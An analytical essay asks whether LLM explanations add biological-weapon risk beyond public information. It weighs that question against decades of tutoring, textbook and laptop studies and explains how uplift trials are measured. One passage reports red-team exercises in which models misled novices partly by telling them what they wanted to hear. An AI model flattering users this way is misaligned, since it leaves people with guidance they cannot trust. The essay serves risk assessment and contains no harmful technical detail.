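# What Tutoring and Textbook Studies Show About Whether AI Explanations Add to Information Already Available

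## The repackaging claim and the tutoring reply

Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from huge amounts of text, including biology research papers, textbooks and online discussions among scientists. Since 2023, AI companies and outside researchers have argued over whether LLMs could help someone build a biological weapon. Every safety framework that a leading AI developer had published by July 2025 mentioned biological risk, according to *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

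The repackaging claim is that if a model was trained on public sources, it adds no risk of its own, because anyone could go to those sources directly. The dispute is over how much the model adds through integration, which means finding, selecting, ordering and explaining existing information for a particular person with a particular question. One reply is that a tutor also repackages what is in the textbook, yet tutored students learn more. Researchers have studied tutoring for decades, so this reply can be checked against evidence.

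### Two forms of the claim

The strong form of the repackaging claim is that integration adds nothing. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, came close to this in a January 2024 interview with TIME. He cited a report by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, as evidence that the models of the day did not make it easier to come up with recipes for bioweapons. His reason was that models learn from public data and reproduce roughly what they have learned, "which means you can get it from Google". LeCun went from a fact about where the information comes from to a conclusion about what a person can do with it.

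LeCun limited the point to existing systems and called future ones "a different story", so anyone who quotes the interview against the models of 2026 goes further than he did. He has since made a similar but broader argument, though not about biology. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports a 2026 talk in which he compared LLMs to the printing press, which spreads knowledge rather than generating it. That comparison fits badly with the strong form of the claim, because LeCun credits the press with mass literacy and the end of feudalism, although a press adds nothing to the books it copies. If that history is right, a technology that only spreads existing knowledge can still greatly change what people are able to do.

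The pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn made a more careful version of the claim in *Propaganda or Science* (2023), an essay on the evidence behind proposals to restrict openly released models. 1a3orn set out two tests. Under the "Principle of Substitution", anyone who wants to restrict LLMs needs evidence that they provide information people cannot easily get from the internet, textbooks or videos. If people could use another source with only a little inconvenience, the LLM does not contribute to the danger. Under the "Blocker Principle", there must also be evidence that missing information is a significant obstacle. For example, if knowledge makes up 0.1% of the difficulty of a project, a perfect source of knowledge removes only that 0.1%.

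The second test leads to the moderate form of the claim, that integration adds something but too little to matter. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons programmes at George Mason University, states it most fully in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley allows that AI tools may help experts diagnose problems in their experiments, but argues that even error-free instructions remain explicit information and do not give a beginner laboratory skill or the judgement to adapt a method to local conditions. Those require tacit knowledge, which is know-how that is hard to convey in words, such as how to handle equipment or judge by eye.

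A single well-run experiment in which integration helps anyone learn anything would refute the claim that it adds nothing, but not the moderate form of the claim, which is about how much integration helps and which tasks are hard.

### The reply in five premises

Some answers to the repackaging claim simply deny its factual basis. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), recalls sceptics saying in 2023 that all the necessary information was on Google, and answers that this was never true: certain key steps and much practical know-how were not there. If Amodei is right, the repackaging claim fails whatever tutors can or cannot do. The tutoring reply is more ambitious, since it grants the critic that every fact is already public and argues that the conclusion still does not follow. Spelled out, it needs five premises:

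1. Having a text is not the same as being able to use it.
2. A tutor adds something even when the content is the same.
3. AI systems can do what such tutors do.
4. The gain reaches the tasks that matter, including work with the hands.
5. Classroom results carry over to a person attempting a rare and difficult harmful project.

The first three premises are enough to defeat the strong form of the repackaging claim. Defeating the moderate form requires all five, and the gain must also be large. People who offer the tutoring analogy in conversation tend to establish the first premise, which few would contest, and then talk as if they had also established the fifth.

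Two sources suggest a gap between having a text and being able to use it. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) describes the public literature in virology as largely indecipherable to people outside the field. Anthropic adds that the internet is full of contradictory and misleading material, so a reader must first work out what to trust. One commenter on 1a3orn's essay, who has a degree in molecular biology, doubted that this gap matters much in practice. The commenter argued that following a long series of complicated instructions is hard, and that a person who could do it with an LLM could probably have found the same information elsewhere. If only able readers can make use of a tutor, the tutor increases the number of capable people by less than it seems.

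The claim that a tutor adds something to the same content is easy to confuse with the claim that a tutor saves people from searching. Jasper Götting, a researcher at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, made the second point in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026). He described a stark difference between typing a question and receiving a synthesized answer, and looking for the pieces oneself and probably failing. That is a real advantage, but a good librarian or a well-chosen textbook would supply much of it. To find out whether explanation itself helps, researchers need a same-content comparison, in which the tutored group and the reading group receive the same information. Nobody has to search, so any gap between the groups must come from the explaining, questioning and correcting.

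There is strong evidence that AI systems know enough to tutor, but that doesn't establish that they can do what tutors do. Anthropic reports that within a year Claude went from scoring below specialist virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting to scoring comfortably above them. It is harder to infer from a test score whether a model can teach a beginner. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points out that novices cannot tell good guidance from bad, so they cannot catch a model's mistakes. Transformer reports that in exercises at Google and Anthropic, where experts tried to get models to help with biological threats, the models generally sped up experts but confused novices, partly by telling them what they wanted to hear.

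Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that people learn hands-on laboratory skills from a mentor beside them and not from reading. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's historical evidence supports this, though it also partly supports the tutoring reply. When Soviet planners moved production of an anthrax weapon to a second site, the staff there had extensive written protocols and samples, and still needed five years. They closed the gaps in their knowledge only after a team from the original institute came to work alongside them, and adapting the process to the site took three more years of experiment. The documents were not enough, and people who could explain and demonstrate made a difference, as the first two premises would predict. But those people were physically present, and how far text, photographs and conversation with a chatbot can replace that is an empirical question.

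The last premise has had the least attention. Students in tutoring studies follow a set syllabus, usually in a school or university that wants them to succeed. A person planning mass harm has no syllabus, may get no feedback for months, and must want to continue. Amodei says the best objection to the worry about biological risk is the gap between what models could do for bad actors and what those people would bother to do. Amodei has rarely seen anyone raise this objection, but considers the gap flimsy protection because motives change and one determined person would be enough.

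### Who compares AI with a tutor

Explicit comparisons of LLMs to tutors are surprisingly hard to find in the debate on biological risk. The clearest is in the comments below 1a3orn's essay, where a co-author of one of the SecureBio papers it criticised wrote that LLMs are useful as "cheap domain experts" and that people could already use the best ones "like a tutor" to explain difficult scientific concepts, including the details of experimental design. Another commenter asked what evidence there was that the real bottleneck is something a tutor can help with, rather than manufacturing. The co-author replied that, as a newcomer to a synthetic biology laboratory, they had mostly needed to ask senior students how to check whether a step had worked, and seldom how to hold a pipette. They said an LLM could probably answer the first kind of question.

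1a3orn replied that a tutor for making a plague would hardly be more useful than a tutor for biotechnology in general, because nearly every question can be phrased innocently. This argument has force against restricting open models in particular, but it does little to support the repackaging claim because it assumes that a biotechnology tutor is useful.

Other sources imply the comparison to a teacher without using the word. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, describes a model as a "virtual substitute for an expert adviser". Amodei compares the help to technical support, with someone patiently helping a non-technical person fix a computer, but over weeks or months. Anthropic describes a "true assistant" that can respond in real time when a process goes wrong, which a website cannot do. All three describe help during a task, whereas a tutor ordinarily aims to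 make a student able to manage alone afterwards. Evidence about one kind of help does not automatically apply to the other.

### Measuring what help adds

The dispute is about uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with AI than with the other sources they would have used. Experimenters measure it against a control group that does not get the help being tested, and the meaning of the result depends on what that group gets instead. 1a3orn's main complaint about the early research was that it had no such group. In one study, students without scientific training asked chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic, and the researchers recorded the answers, but no second group tried the same thing with a search engine. The SecureBio co-author conceded that their own paper, which also lacked a control group, would have been considerably more rigorous with one that used Google. *The Reality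 of AI and Biorisk*, a 2024 review of the research, judged the studies to be at an early stage and often speculative or limited in their methods.

Karnofsky describes an ideal experiment in which determined, reasonably talented people without relevant expertise would attempt the whole dangerous project with basic equipment, search engines, textbooks and an AI model. A control group would have everything except the model. Nobody could run this experiment, so Karnofsky proposes harmless stand-ins. One is effectively a tutoring experiment, in which a human expert plays the part of a future AI and advises participants by text chat, while a control group works without the expert.

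Studies of teaching usually report their results as an effect size in standard deviations (SD). The SD measures how spread out scores are; "sigma" means the same thing. The calculation is

effect size = (average score with the tutor − average score of the control group) ÷ SD.

If scores on a test have an SD of 10 points and tutored students average 3 points more than the control group, the effect is 0.3 SD. When scores follow a bell curve, an effect size converts into a percentile. A student at the control group's median outscores 50% of that group. A gain of 0.3 SD raises that to about 62%, and a gain of 2 SD raises it to about 98%. Effects also tend to be larger on narrow tests, which cover exactly what the tutor taught and which the researchers often wrote themselves, than on broad standardized tests of the same subject.

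Trials of practical tasks more often count successes and report a risk ratio, which is the success rate in one group divided by the success rate in the other. Amodei writes that the models of mid-2025 were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas, which is a risk ratio of 2 to 3.

The two measures can give different impressions of the same gain. If half of all people can do a task and help raises everyone's ability by 0.3 SD, the share who succeed rises from 50% to 62%, a risk ratio of about 1.2. If only people at least 2 SD above the average can do the task, the same help raises the share from about 2.3% to about 4.5%, nearly doubling the number of successes. This arithmetic assumes that everyone gains equally and that the bell curve holds far from the middle, and neither assumption is safe for rare and difficult tasks. Still, it is a reason not to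 assume that a gain of 0.3 SD is trivial.

Researchers express the uncertainty in any such figure as a confidence interval. A 95% interval comes from a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the experiment. Intervals are often wide when few people succeed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial with 153 novices in which the risk ratio for completing the core tasks was 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI reducing the success rate to about a quarter of its level without AI, or raising it to about two and a half times that level.

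Studies also differ in when they measure the effect of help. Assisted performance is how well someone does a task while help is available, and unassisted learning is what they can do after the help is gone. Someone who follows a navigation app across a city performs well but may learn nothing about the streets. Tutoring studies mostly test students after the tutor has left, whereas biology trials mostly test people while they still have the AI. In Anthropic's trials, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a weapon, and those who had Claude throughout scored much higher than a group with only the internet. Scale Labs likewise reports that novices with AI consistently outperformed an internet-only group on computer-based biology tasks. Assisted performance may be all that matters for someone who can use the chatbot from beginning to end. It matters less if the model starts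 refusing, or if the work depends on skills the person must have themselves.

### One tutor and four control groups

An invented example shows how much a tutor's measured effect depends on the comparison. A tutor teaches introductory statistics for a month, and the students then average 70 points on a test with a standard deviation of 10. Four researchers evaluate this tutor, each with a different control group.

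| What the control group gets | Its average score | Effect of the tutor | Where the median student moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 2.0 SD | 98th percentile |
| An ordinary class | 62 | 0.8 SD | 79th percentile |
| The internet | 65 | 0.5 SD | 69th percentile |
| A good textbook | 67 | 0.3 SD | 62nd percentile |

The tutor and the tutored students are the same in every row. A researcher whose control group got nothing has measured the value of being taught statistics at all, and could report a large benefit. Giving the control group a textbook comes much closer to measuring integration, because the textbook's author has already selected and ordered the material. In the example, the internet group does slightly worse than the textbook group because we assume people lose time looking for the right pages. The result could easily be reversed, since a real control group would also find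 video lessons and forum answers online, where other people have already done the integration. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, participants both with and without AI named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Only the last two rows are relevant to the repackaging claim, and the most famous result in tutoring research belongs to neither. In 1984, the psychologist Benjamin Bloom reported that tutored students scored 2 SD higher than students in an ordinary class. But the tutored students were also working under mastery learning, in which a teacher tests, corrects and retests students until they reach a set score and can move on.

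## What Bloom found and what later tutoring studies found

Bloom took the 2 SD figure from experiments in the doctoral dissertations of two of his students at the University of Chicago, Joanne Anania and Arthur J. Burke, and made it the subject of a 1984 essay, "The 2 Sigma Problem". The problem was that no school system could afford a tutor for every child, so Bloom asked educators to find a way of teaching groups that worked as well as tutoring. People who build educational software have quoted the figure ever since. In 2023 Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, promoted an AI tutor in a talk called "The Two Sigma Solution".

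Later reviews put the typical effect of tutoring at about a fifth of Bloom's figure, and the effect of large school programmes is smaller still. The reasons for this difference matter more to the repackaging claim than the averages do, because most of them have little to do with how well a tutor explains things.

### The experiments by Anania and Burke

Paul von Hippel, a professor of public affairs at the University of Texas, read both dissertations for Education Next's *Two-Sigma Tutoring* (2024). He found small, well-designed experiments, which was more than he had expected from forty-year-old student work that nobody had replicated. Anania and Burke randomly assigned children in the 4th, 5th and 8th grades (roughly ages 9 to 14) to ordinary whole-class lessons, whole-class lessons with mastery learning, which included a quiz at the end of each unit, or tutoring with mastery learning.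 The 4th and 5th graders studied probability and the 8th graders studied cartography. Anania and Burke chose these topics because they were new to the children.

The teaching lasted three weeks. No More Marking's *Bloom's famous 2 sigma tutoring paper is incredibly misleading*, a critique that draws on one of the two dissertations, reports a couple of hundred students in total. They had eleven 40-minute lessons, according to the critique, and took the final test straight afterwards. The tutored students beat the ordinary class by about 2 SD on that test, but nobody knows whether the difference lasted.

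Kurt VanLehn, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, went back to the dissertations for a 2011 review of human and computer tutors, in a passage that the blog Isegoria reproduces. He found that tutors taught three students at a time in five of the six experiments, and only one experiment used one-to-one tutoring. That experiment had an effect of 1.95 SD, about the same as the others. The tutors were undergraduates studying education who had met the experimenter every day for a week of training.

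### Taking the 2 SD apart

According to von Hippel, the class that had mastery learning but no tutors scored about 1.1 SD above the ordinary class, which leaves about 0.9 SD for tutoring. Kulik and Fletcher (2016), in *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, split the same results slightly differently, with 1.2 SD for mastery learning and 0.8 for tutoring. They point out that neither Anania nor Burke tested tutoring without mastery learning, so we cannot know from these experiments what tutoring alone would have achieved.

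Bloom knew that mastery learning gave the tutored students extra quizzes, but wrote that these students needed very little correction. Anania's results contradict that claim. Her tutored students scored 11 percentage points higher on the retest than on the first quiz in week one, 20 points higher in week two and 30 in week three. Some of that rise would have happened anyway, because students who do badly on one quiz tend to do better on the next. But 30 points is a large improvement, and psychologists have since repeatedly found that people learn from being tested, especially when someone then explains their mistakes.

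The tutored students also got more teaching. Burke put the difference at about an hour a week. Eleven 40-minute lessons over three weeks come to just under two and a half hours a week, so an extra hour is roughly 40% more. The mastery-learning class presumably had a good part of this extra time too, since it did corrections and retests. If so, the extra time mostly helps to explain the 1.1 SD gap between mastery learning and conventional teaching, not the 0.9 SD gap between tutoring and mastery learning.

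Other differences do affect the 0.9. The tutors were trained to summarize often, go step by step, give enough examples, ask leading questions and praise progress, but the class teachers were not. Anania and Burke could have measured the training's effect by also giving it to some class teachers, but they did not. Earlier studies had found no larger effects from trained tutors than from untrained ones, so the training may not have mattered much.

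The pass mark is a more serious complication. VanLehn, citing Anania's dissertation, writes that tutored students had to reach 90% before moving on, while the mastery-learning class needed only 80%. He thinks this difference alone could explain the tutors' advantage. Von Hippel contradicts him on Anania's study, giving thresholds of 80% there and 90% in Burke's, and does not mention a lower mark for the class. Nintil's *On Bloom's two sigma problem*, a long review of this research, reports that mastery programmes with a pass mark above 90% did noticeably better than those with lower ones, which is some reason to think a higher mark would matter.

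Finally, the tutoring in Anania's and Burke's studies replaced class, whereas students in most real programmes attend class and also see a tutor. A 1982 review by Peter Cohen, James Kulik and Chen-Lin Kulik found tutoring about 50% more effective when it replaced class than when it was added to class. This makes these studies a less direct guide to school programmes, though their design is arguably closer to learning a subject entirely from a chatbot.

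### Narrow tests and broad tests

Even 0.9 SD would be an extraordinary result on a regular school exam, but it is much less surprising on a test covering three weeks of probability lessons. Cohen, Kulik and Kulik reviewed 65 studies and found an average effect of 0.84 SD on narrow tests and 0.27 SD on standardized tests. The 0.9 SD that Anania and Burke found is therefore about what one would expect from good tutoring measured with a narrow test.

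Sources disagree about the overall average in that review. Von Hippel gives 0.33 SD, while Kulik and Fletcher give 0.40. Kulik co-wrote both reviews, so his figure deserves some weight, but both figures are far below 2 SD. Only one of the 65 studies, a 1972 dissertation in which 32 students had tutors, reported an effect that large. Bloom also had an estimate of 0.40, from a summary of earlier reviews by Herbert Walberg of the University of Illinois at Chicago. Walberg had described it as the effect of tutoring. Bloom relabelled it as the effect of remedial tutoring by other students, and put the 2.00 that his own students had found at the top of his table.

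Narrow tests give larger effects for several reasons. Beginners improve quickly, so a large difference can appear between groups when the topic is new to them. A test that closely follows the tutor's lessons may also include things the control group never studied, although this was less of a problem for Anania and Burke, whose classes covered the same topics as the tutors. Scores also usually vary less in a small group of similar students, which can make the effect larger, since a gain of 5 points is 0.5 SD if the SD is 10 points and 1 SD if it is 5.

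Mastery learning shows the same pattern. A 1990 review by Kulik and colleagues, which Nintil summarizes, found an effect of about 0.5 SD on tests written by teachers or experimenters, but 0.08 SD on standardized tests. In one of the older studies, children taught this way were 0.64 SD ahead on the experimenters' own mathematics test and still 0.49 SD ahead three months later, but the difference on an outside mathematics test was negligible. The children learned and remembered what they were taught, but did not get better at mathematics in general.

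The education researcher Robert Slavin argued in 1987 that mastery learning mainly keeps teachers and students focused on a fixed list of objectives. In studies that lasted at least four weeks and gave both groups the same teaching time, he found a median effect of about zero on broad tests and about 0.26 standard deviations on narrow ones. Bloom replied that he preferred narrow tests because they cover exactly what the teacher set out to teach.

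For schools, Slavin's view is more convincing, because a school wants children to be good at mathematics and not only at last month's unit. It is less clear that his view holds for the repackaging claim. Someone who asks a chatbot how to do one particular thing does not care about their score on a general biology exam. The narrow test is closer to their situation, so it would be a mistake to dismiss the 0.84 SD as an artefact and keep only the 0.27. But the narrow figure comes mostly from comparisons with ordinary schooling, so it does not measure how the same students would have done with a good book.

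### The average across many trials

Since Bloom's essay, researchers have run hundreds of randomized trials of tutoring. In *The Impressive Effects of Tutoring on PreK-12 Learning*, a meta-analysis, Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan (2020) pooled the results of 96 of them. The average effect was 0.37 SD, enough to move the median student to about the 64th percentile, and none of the 96 trials found an effect of 2 SD. The version they published in 2024 has a lower average of about 0.29 SD.

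Teachers and trained assistants did better as tutors than volunteers and parents, and tutoring during the school day did better than tutoring after school. Nickow and colleagues suspect that the weaker programmes showed smaller effects partly because much of the planned tutoring never happened. In such trials, researchers usually count everyone offered a tutor, including those who did not turn up.

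An average effect of 0.3 or 0.4 SD is still large by the standards of education research. According to von Hippel, a 2020 review by Matthew Kraft of Brown University found that most educational interventions have effects of 0.1 SD or less. "Two sigma" is a bad number to cite as evidence that tutors matter, but the tutoring reply does not depend on Bloom, because better evidence supports it.

VanLehn's 2011 review has a much higher average. His slides for a 2012 talk, *Intelligent tutoring systems (ITS) for online learning*, list ten comparisons of human tutoring with no tutoring, with a mean effect of 0.79 SD. Kulik and Fletcher calculate that the mean falls to 0.68 without Anania's experiment. The review is especially relevant because its abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How good are computers as tutors?* (2013), defines "no tutoring" as instruction that teaches the same content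 without a tutor. Comparing tutoring with that kind of instruction is closer to a test of integration than comparing it with whatever a school happened to be doing. But ten comparisons are few, and "instruction" can include much more than a text. Experiments that hold the content strictly constant are a separate, smaller body of work.

### Effects shrink as programmes grow

The largest meta-analysis so far covers 265 randomized trials. Kraft, Schueler and Falken (2024), in *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?*, found an average effect of 0.42 SD, but with so much variation that a new programme could plausibly land anywhere from −0.31 to 1.16 SD. Most of the trials were small, and 59% of them tutored fewer than 100 students. When Kraft and colleagues grouped the trials by the number of students tutored, the average fell steadily:

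| Students tutored | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 | 0.55 SD |
| 100 to 399 | 0.32 SD |
| 400 to 999 | 0.25 SD |
| 1,000 or more | 0.14 SD |

Narrow tests explain little of this, since removing the tests that researchers had written themselves lowered the overall average by only 0.07 SD. When Kraft and colleagues kept only American programmes with standardized tests, the effect was 0.21 SD for programmes with 400 to 999 students and 0.16 SD for those with 1,000 or more. The last figure is imprecise because only nine of the 265 trials were that large.

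Results from Chicago show how much the effect of tutoring depends on how schools deliver it. Between 2008 and 2012, four large American school districts paid private companies $1,100 to $2,000 per eligible student for tutoring. In an evaluation von Hippel describes, Carolyn Heinrich and colleagues found that students averaged only about half an hour a week with a tutor, usually in a group and outside school hours. Tutoring had a positive effect only in Chicago, where it was 0.06 SD.

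Some of the city's most disadvantaged high schools then began working with Saga Education, which trains its tutors for 100 hours before the school year. Each tutor teaches two students at a time for 45 minutes a day, as part of the normal timetable, and ends every session with a short quiz. Jonathan Guryan and colleagues found that the tutoring raised mathematics scores by 0.16 to 0.37 SD and cost $3,500 to $4,300 per student per year.

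After the pandemic, the University of Chicago Education Lab and the research organization MDRC tested whether other places could get similar results. K-12 Dive reported their early finding that tutored students in Chicago and in Fulton County, Georgia, gained two-thirds of a school year in mathematics in 2022-23. The following year the researchers randomized 17,330 students across eight sites. *Personalized Learning Initiative Interim Report* (Bhatt, Chau and colleagues, 2025) found gains of 0.06 to 0.09 SD, or one to two months of learning, for students who took part.

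Bhatt and colleagues think the main problem was too little tutoring time. Students at the eight sites received between about 11 and 38 hours of tutoring in the year, depending on the site, compared with 34 to 82 hours in the earlier Saga studies. The gain per minute looked similar in both. If that is right, tutoring remained about as effective as it spread, but students got less of it. This evidence is weaker than a randomized comparison because nobody assigned sites to give more or fewer hours, and the researchers fitted lines that assume the gain is proportional to the minutes of tutoring.

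Other large programmes have done no better. Kraft and colleagues report that a programme in Nashville's public schools, which hired their own teachers as tutors and had good attendance, raised reading scores by 0.09 SD but had no average effect in mathematics. It served more than 4,000 students. England's national programme was associated with gains of 0.06 SD in mathematics and 0.03 SD in English for primary pupils, and none for pupils aged about 14 to 16. Auditors in the Australian state of Victoria found no significant effect from a state-wide scheme. These studies were not randomized trials, so differences between the tutored and untutored students could have distorted the results, but all of them found either small effects or no significant effect.

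Kraft and colleagues consider several explanations for the decline. Larger programmes assign more students to each tutor and give them less time. They also include students who may have less to gain, and their day-to-day quality often drops. Part of the decline may not be real. Researchers may be less likely to publish small trials with disappointing results, although the evidence on this is mixed. Small trials also often recruit similar students, and the narrow spread of their scores makes an effect look bigger.

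The small effects at scale reflect problems of delivery, such as too few tutors, crowded timetables and missed sessions, so critics of AI risk would be wrong to cite them as evidence that tutoring hardly works. A chatbot is available at any hour and doesn't have to divide its time among eight students. It doesn't solve poor attendance, however, because it can't help students who don't use it.

### What the comparison groups got

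These studies do not establish whether a tutor adds to information a person already has, because almost all of the control groups received ordinary schooling rather than the same content without a tutor. Kraft and colleagues excluded studies in which a book or computer program gave the individual instruction without a human tutor. This was sensible for their purpose, but it means that their 265 trials do not compare tutors with books. In about half of the trials, tutors were helping young children learn to read, and those children could not yet have used a textbook instead.

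Tutored students also got several things besides explanation, and these differed from study to study.

| Comparison | What the comparison group got | What tutored students got besides explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Anania and Burke: tutoring against ordinary class | Lessons on the same topic | Retests, correction, about an hour more a week |
| Anania and Burke: tutoring against mastery learning | Lessons on the same topic, with retests and correction | Smaller groups, trained instructors, possibly a higher pass mark |
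| Most trials in Nickow and colleagues | Usual schooling | More teaching time, practice, quick feedback, a relationship with the tutor |
| VanLehn's ten comparisons | The same content without a tutor | Guided practice, with hints and feedback along the way |

The results of real studies depend on the control group as much as those of the invented statistics tutor did. A 2014 review by Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper, cited by Kulik and Fletcher, found that college students who used computer tutors scored 0.86 SD higher than students who had no instruction, 0.37 SD higher than students in conventional classes, and 0.25 SD lower than students with human tutors.

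VanLehn's comparison of human tutors with older computer programs also suggests that practice with feedback matters more than the tutor's explanations. The programs commented on each step as a student solved a problem, mostly by marking it and giving hints, and could not hold an open conversation. Their average advantage over no tutoring was still 0.76 SD, almost the same as the 0.79 SD for human tutors. In ten direct comparisons, the humans were ahead by 0.21 SD, but only three of the ten differences were statistically reliable.

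The Chicago researchers' results suggest the same thing. Some of their sites tested a cheaper programme in which up to eight students shared a tutor and, at most of these sites, spent part of their time on educational software. In one district, the cheaper version used software and no tutor. Students gained 0.085 SD on average in the cheaper programmes and 0.055 SD in the more expensive ones. The difference is too small, and the sites too varied, to show that the cheaper model is better. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that close personal explanation produced the gains.

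In *What Do Human Tutors Do?*, VanLehn reviews research based on recorded tutoring sessions. Tutors usually go through a set of problems in order of difficulty and adjust the pace. They demonstrate how to solve a problem, let the student try, and gradually withdraw their help. They notice nearly every error but rarely work out the misunderstanding behind it. Telling tutors about the misunderstanding does not usually make them more effective, but telling them which correct ideas the student lacks does. Novice tutors explain a lot, while experienced ones let the student do as much of the work as possible. VanLehn concludes that students rarely master a concept or a skill from an explanation alone, and credits tutoring's success to engagement, practice at the right level and feedback.

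This weakens the tutoring reply in one respect, because human tutors seem to do less integration than people imagine, and much of their effect comes from making students practise. A chatbot that only answers questions would provide neither that push to practise nor the accountability of having to face a tutor every day.

But people also use chatbots differently from how students use tutors. Students seldom ask human tutors questions. In 28 hours of typed tutoring with medical students, researchers counted only about three substantial student questions per hour. The tutor set the agenda and the student followed it. Chatbot users mostly set the agenda themselves, asking question after question about whatever they're stuck on. Tutoring trials contain very little of this, so they could overstate or understate what a chatbot adds to a text.

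## What happens when people are only given the material

Development economists have tested the effect of a text on its own more directly than tutoring trials, which reveal little about it. Schools in many poor countries had hardly any books or computers, and aid agencies wanted to know whether supplying them would raise test scores.

When a critic of AI risk says that information is already available, they could mean any of four things:

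- Availability: the material exists and the person can get hold of it.
- Findability: the person can pick out the relevant and reliable parts.
- Comprehension: the person understands those parts.
- Use: the person works through the material and applies it.

The repackaging claim rests on the inference that if information is available, people can use it. A free textbook that follows the school syllabus makes the information available and removes most of the difficulty of finding it, so if pupils who get one learn no more than pupils who don't, the problem must be in understanding the material or using it.

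### Free textbooks in Kenya

In late 1995, education officials chose 100 primary schools in two rural districts of Kenya for an aid programme run by a Dutch charity. About 80% of the pupils were in classes with fewer than one school-owned English textbook for every 20 children. In early 1996, the programme gave the official government textbooks to every fourth school on an alphabetical list, 25 in total. Glewwe, Kremer and Moulin (2007), in *Many Children Left Behind*, compared these schools with the rest.

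The programme supplied roughly one book for every two pupils, in English, mathematics or science depending on the grade. In the subjects it covered, the textbook schools had 0.74 books per pupil, including books parents had bought, and the other schools had 0.19.

After a year the average score in the textbook schools was 0.02 SD higher, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The researchers' most precise method compared subjects with new books to subjects without them, and ruled out an average gain of 0.07 SD or more. It assumes that a book in one subject does not affect scores in another, but two other methods also put the effect close to zero. The average hides a large difference between pupils:

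| Pupils, by score before the programme | Effect after one year |
|---|---|
| Weakest fifth | −0.05 SD |
| Second fifth | −0.02 SD |
| Middle fifth | 0.03 SD |
| Fourth fifth | 0.14 SD |
| Strongest fifth | 0.22 SD |

Only the gains in the top two groups were statistically significant, and the 0.14 only marginally. Other results also suggest that textbooks mainly helped stronger pupils. In grade 8, which only stronger pupils reach, 43% of pupils in the textbook schools went on to secondary school, compared with 38% elsewhere. Another 25 schools later received cash grants and spent 43% of the money on textbooks, and again only the strongest fifth clearly gained. Books were also a very cheap way to help the strongest fifth. J-PAL, a research network that evaluates anti-poverty programmes, estimates their gain at 3.56 SD per $100 spent.

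Glewwe and colleagues think the books were too hard for most pupils. The books were in English, most pupils' third language. In 50 of the schools, researchers asked the middle-ranked pupil in each grade to read from the English textbook. Only 16% of these pupils could do it in grade 3 and 28% in grade 4, compared with 67% in grade 5 and over 90% in grades 6 to 8.

Language can't be the whole explanation, because the books had no significant average effect in grades 6 to 8 either. Glewwe and colleagues argue more broadly that the curriculum suited the strongest pupils and assumed that everyone had mastered the earlier grades. Many pupils had not mastered them, because pupils and teachers were each absent about a fifth of the time. A child who can read every word of a chapter on fractions may still not understand it after missing the chapters before it. The researchers also used easier tests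 in the second year, in case the first tests were too hard to detect progress, but the result was the same.

Part of the problem may have been that textbooks went unused in many lessons. In the second year, observers saw textbooks used in 62% of lessons in the textbook schools and 46% in the comparison schools, a much smaller gap than the one in supply.

Glewwe and colleagues describe an earlier trial in Nicaragua in which first-grade classes randomly assigned to receive mathematics workbooks scored a third of a standard deviation higher after a year, with no sign that stronger pupils gained more. The workbooks may have worked where the Kenyan textbooks did not because they gave children exercises to do. The Kenyan result therefore shows only that those textbooks did little for weak pupils, not that printed material never helps them.

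Most earlier studies of textbooks had found benefits, but they usually compared pupils who happened to have books with pupils who did not. When Glewwe and colleagues made the same kind of comparison in their own data, pupils who owned textbooks scored 0.12 SD higher, after adjusting for their parents' education and land. Parents probably tend to buy books for children who are already doing well, so some of the difference is probably due to the children's ability rather than the books.

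### Laptops and internet access

The One Laptop per Child initiative supplied far more material than a textbook programme could. In Peru, its largest customer, the laptops came with about 200 e-books, sections of Wikipedia and 39 applications, but no internet connection, according to *Laptops in the Long-Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2024). The study followed 531 rural primary schools, 296 of them chosen at random to join the programme from 2009. By the end of that year, almost every pupil in the chosen schools had a laptop.

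The same team summarized ten years of results in *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru* (2026). They ruled out an average gain of more than 0.05 SD on the national second-grade exams. They also found no effect on whether pupils finished primary or secondary school or enrolled at university. From 2011 the government also gave some laptops to the comparison schools, which could have hidden a benefit, but the results were the same for the earlier years, when the difference in access was larger.

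Many pupils in Kenya could not follow the books, whereas pupils in Peru seem to have made little academic use of the laptops. Teachers in the programme were more likely than other teachers to have had training, but they were no better with computers, and computer use in lessons rose only slightly. Pupils used the laptops more at home and became better at operating them, but did not improve in language, memory or abstract reasoning. Cueto and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is often "not availability but effective use".

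Because these laptops were offline, the trial can't show what internet access does. Cueto and colleagues cite two other Peruvian studies of internet access. A trial in Lima gave primary school pupils laptops with internet access at home and found no short-term effect on their school performance. Lakdawala and colleagues followed schools as they were connected to the internet and found gains of 0.02 to 0.03 SD after one year and 0.06 to 0.11 SD after five. The schools weren't connected at random, so they may have been improving for other reasons. But we would expect gains to grow over several years if teachers were slowly learning to use the internet.

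### Software that matches the pupil's level

If the Kenyan books failed because they were too advanced, material at the right level should help the weaker pupils most. Mindspark, a computer program from the Indian company Educational Initiatives, tests each child and sets exercises at the level the child has reached. In 2019 Karthik Muralidharan, Abhijeet Singh and Alejandro Ganimian published a trial of the program in after-school centres in Delhi. Within four and a half months, children offered a place were ahead of those not offered one by 0.37 SD in mathematics and 0.23 SD in Hindi.

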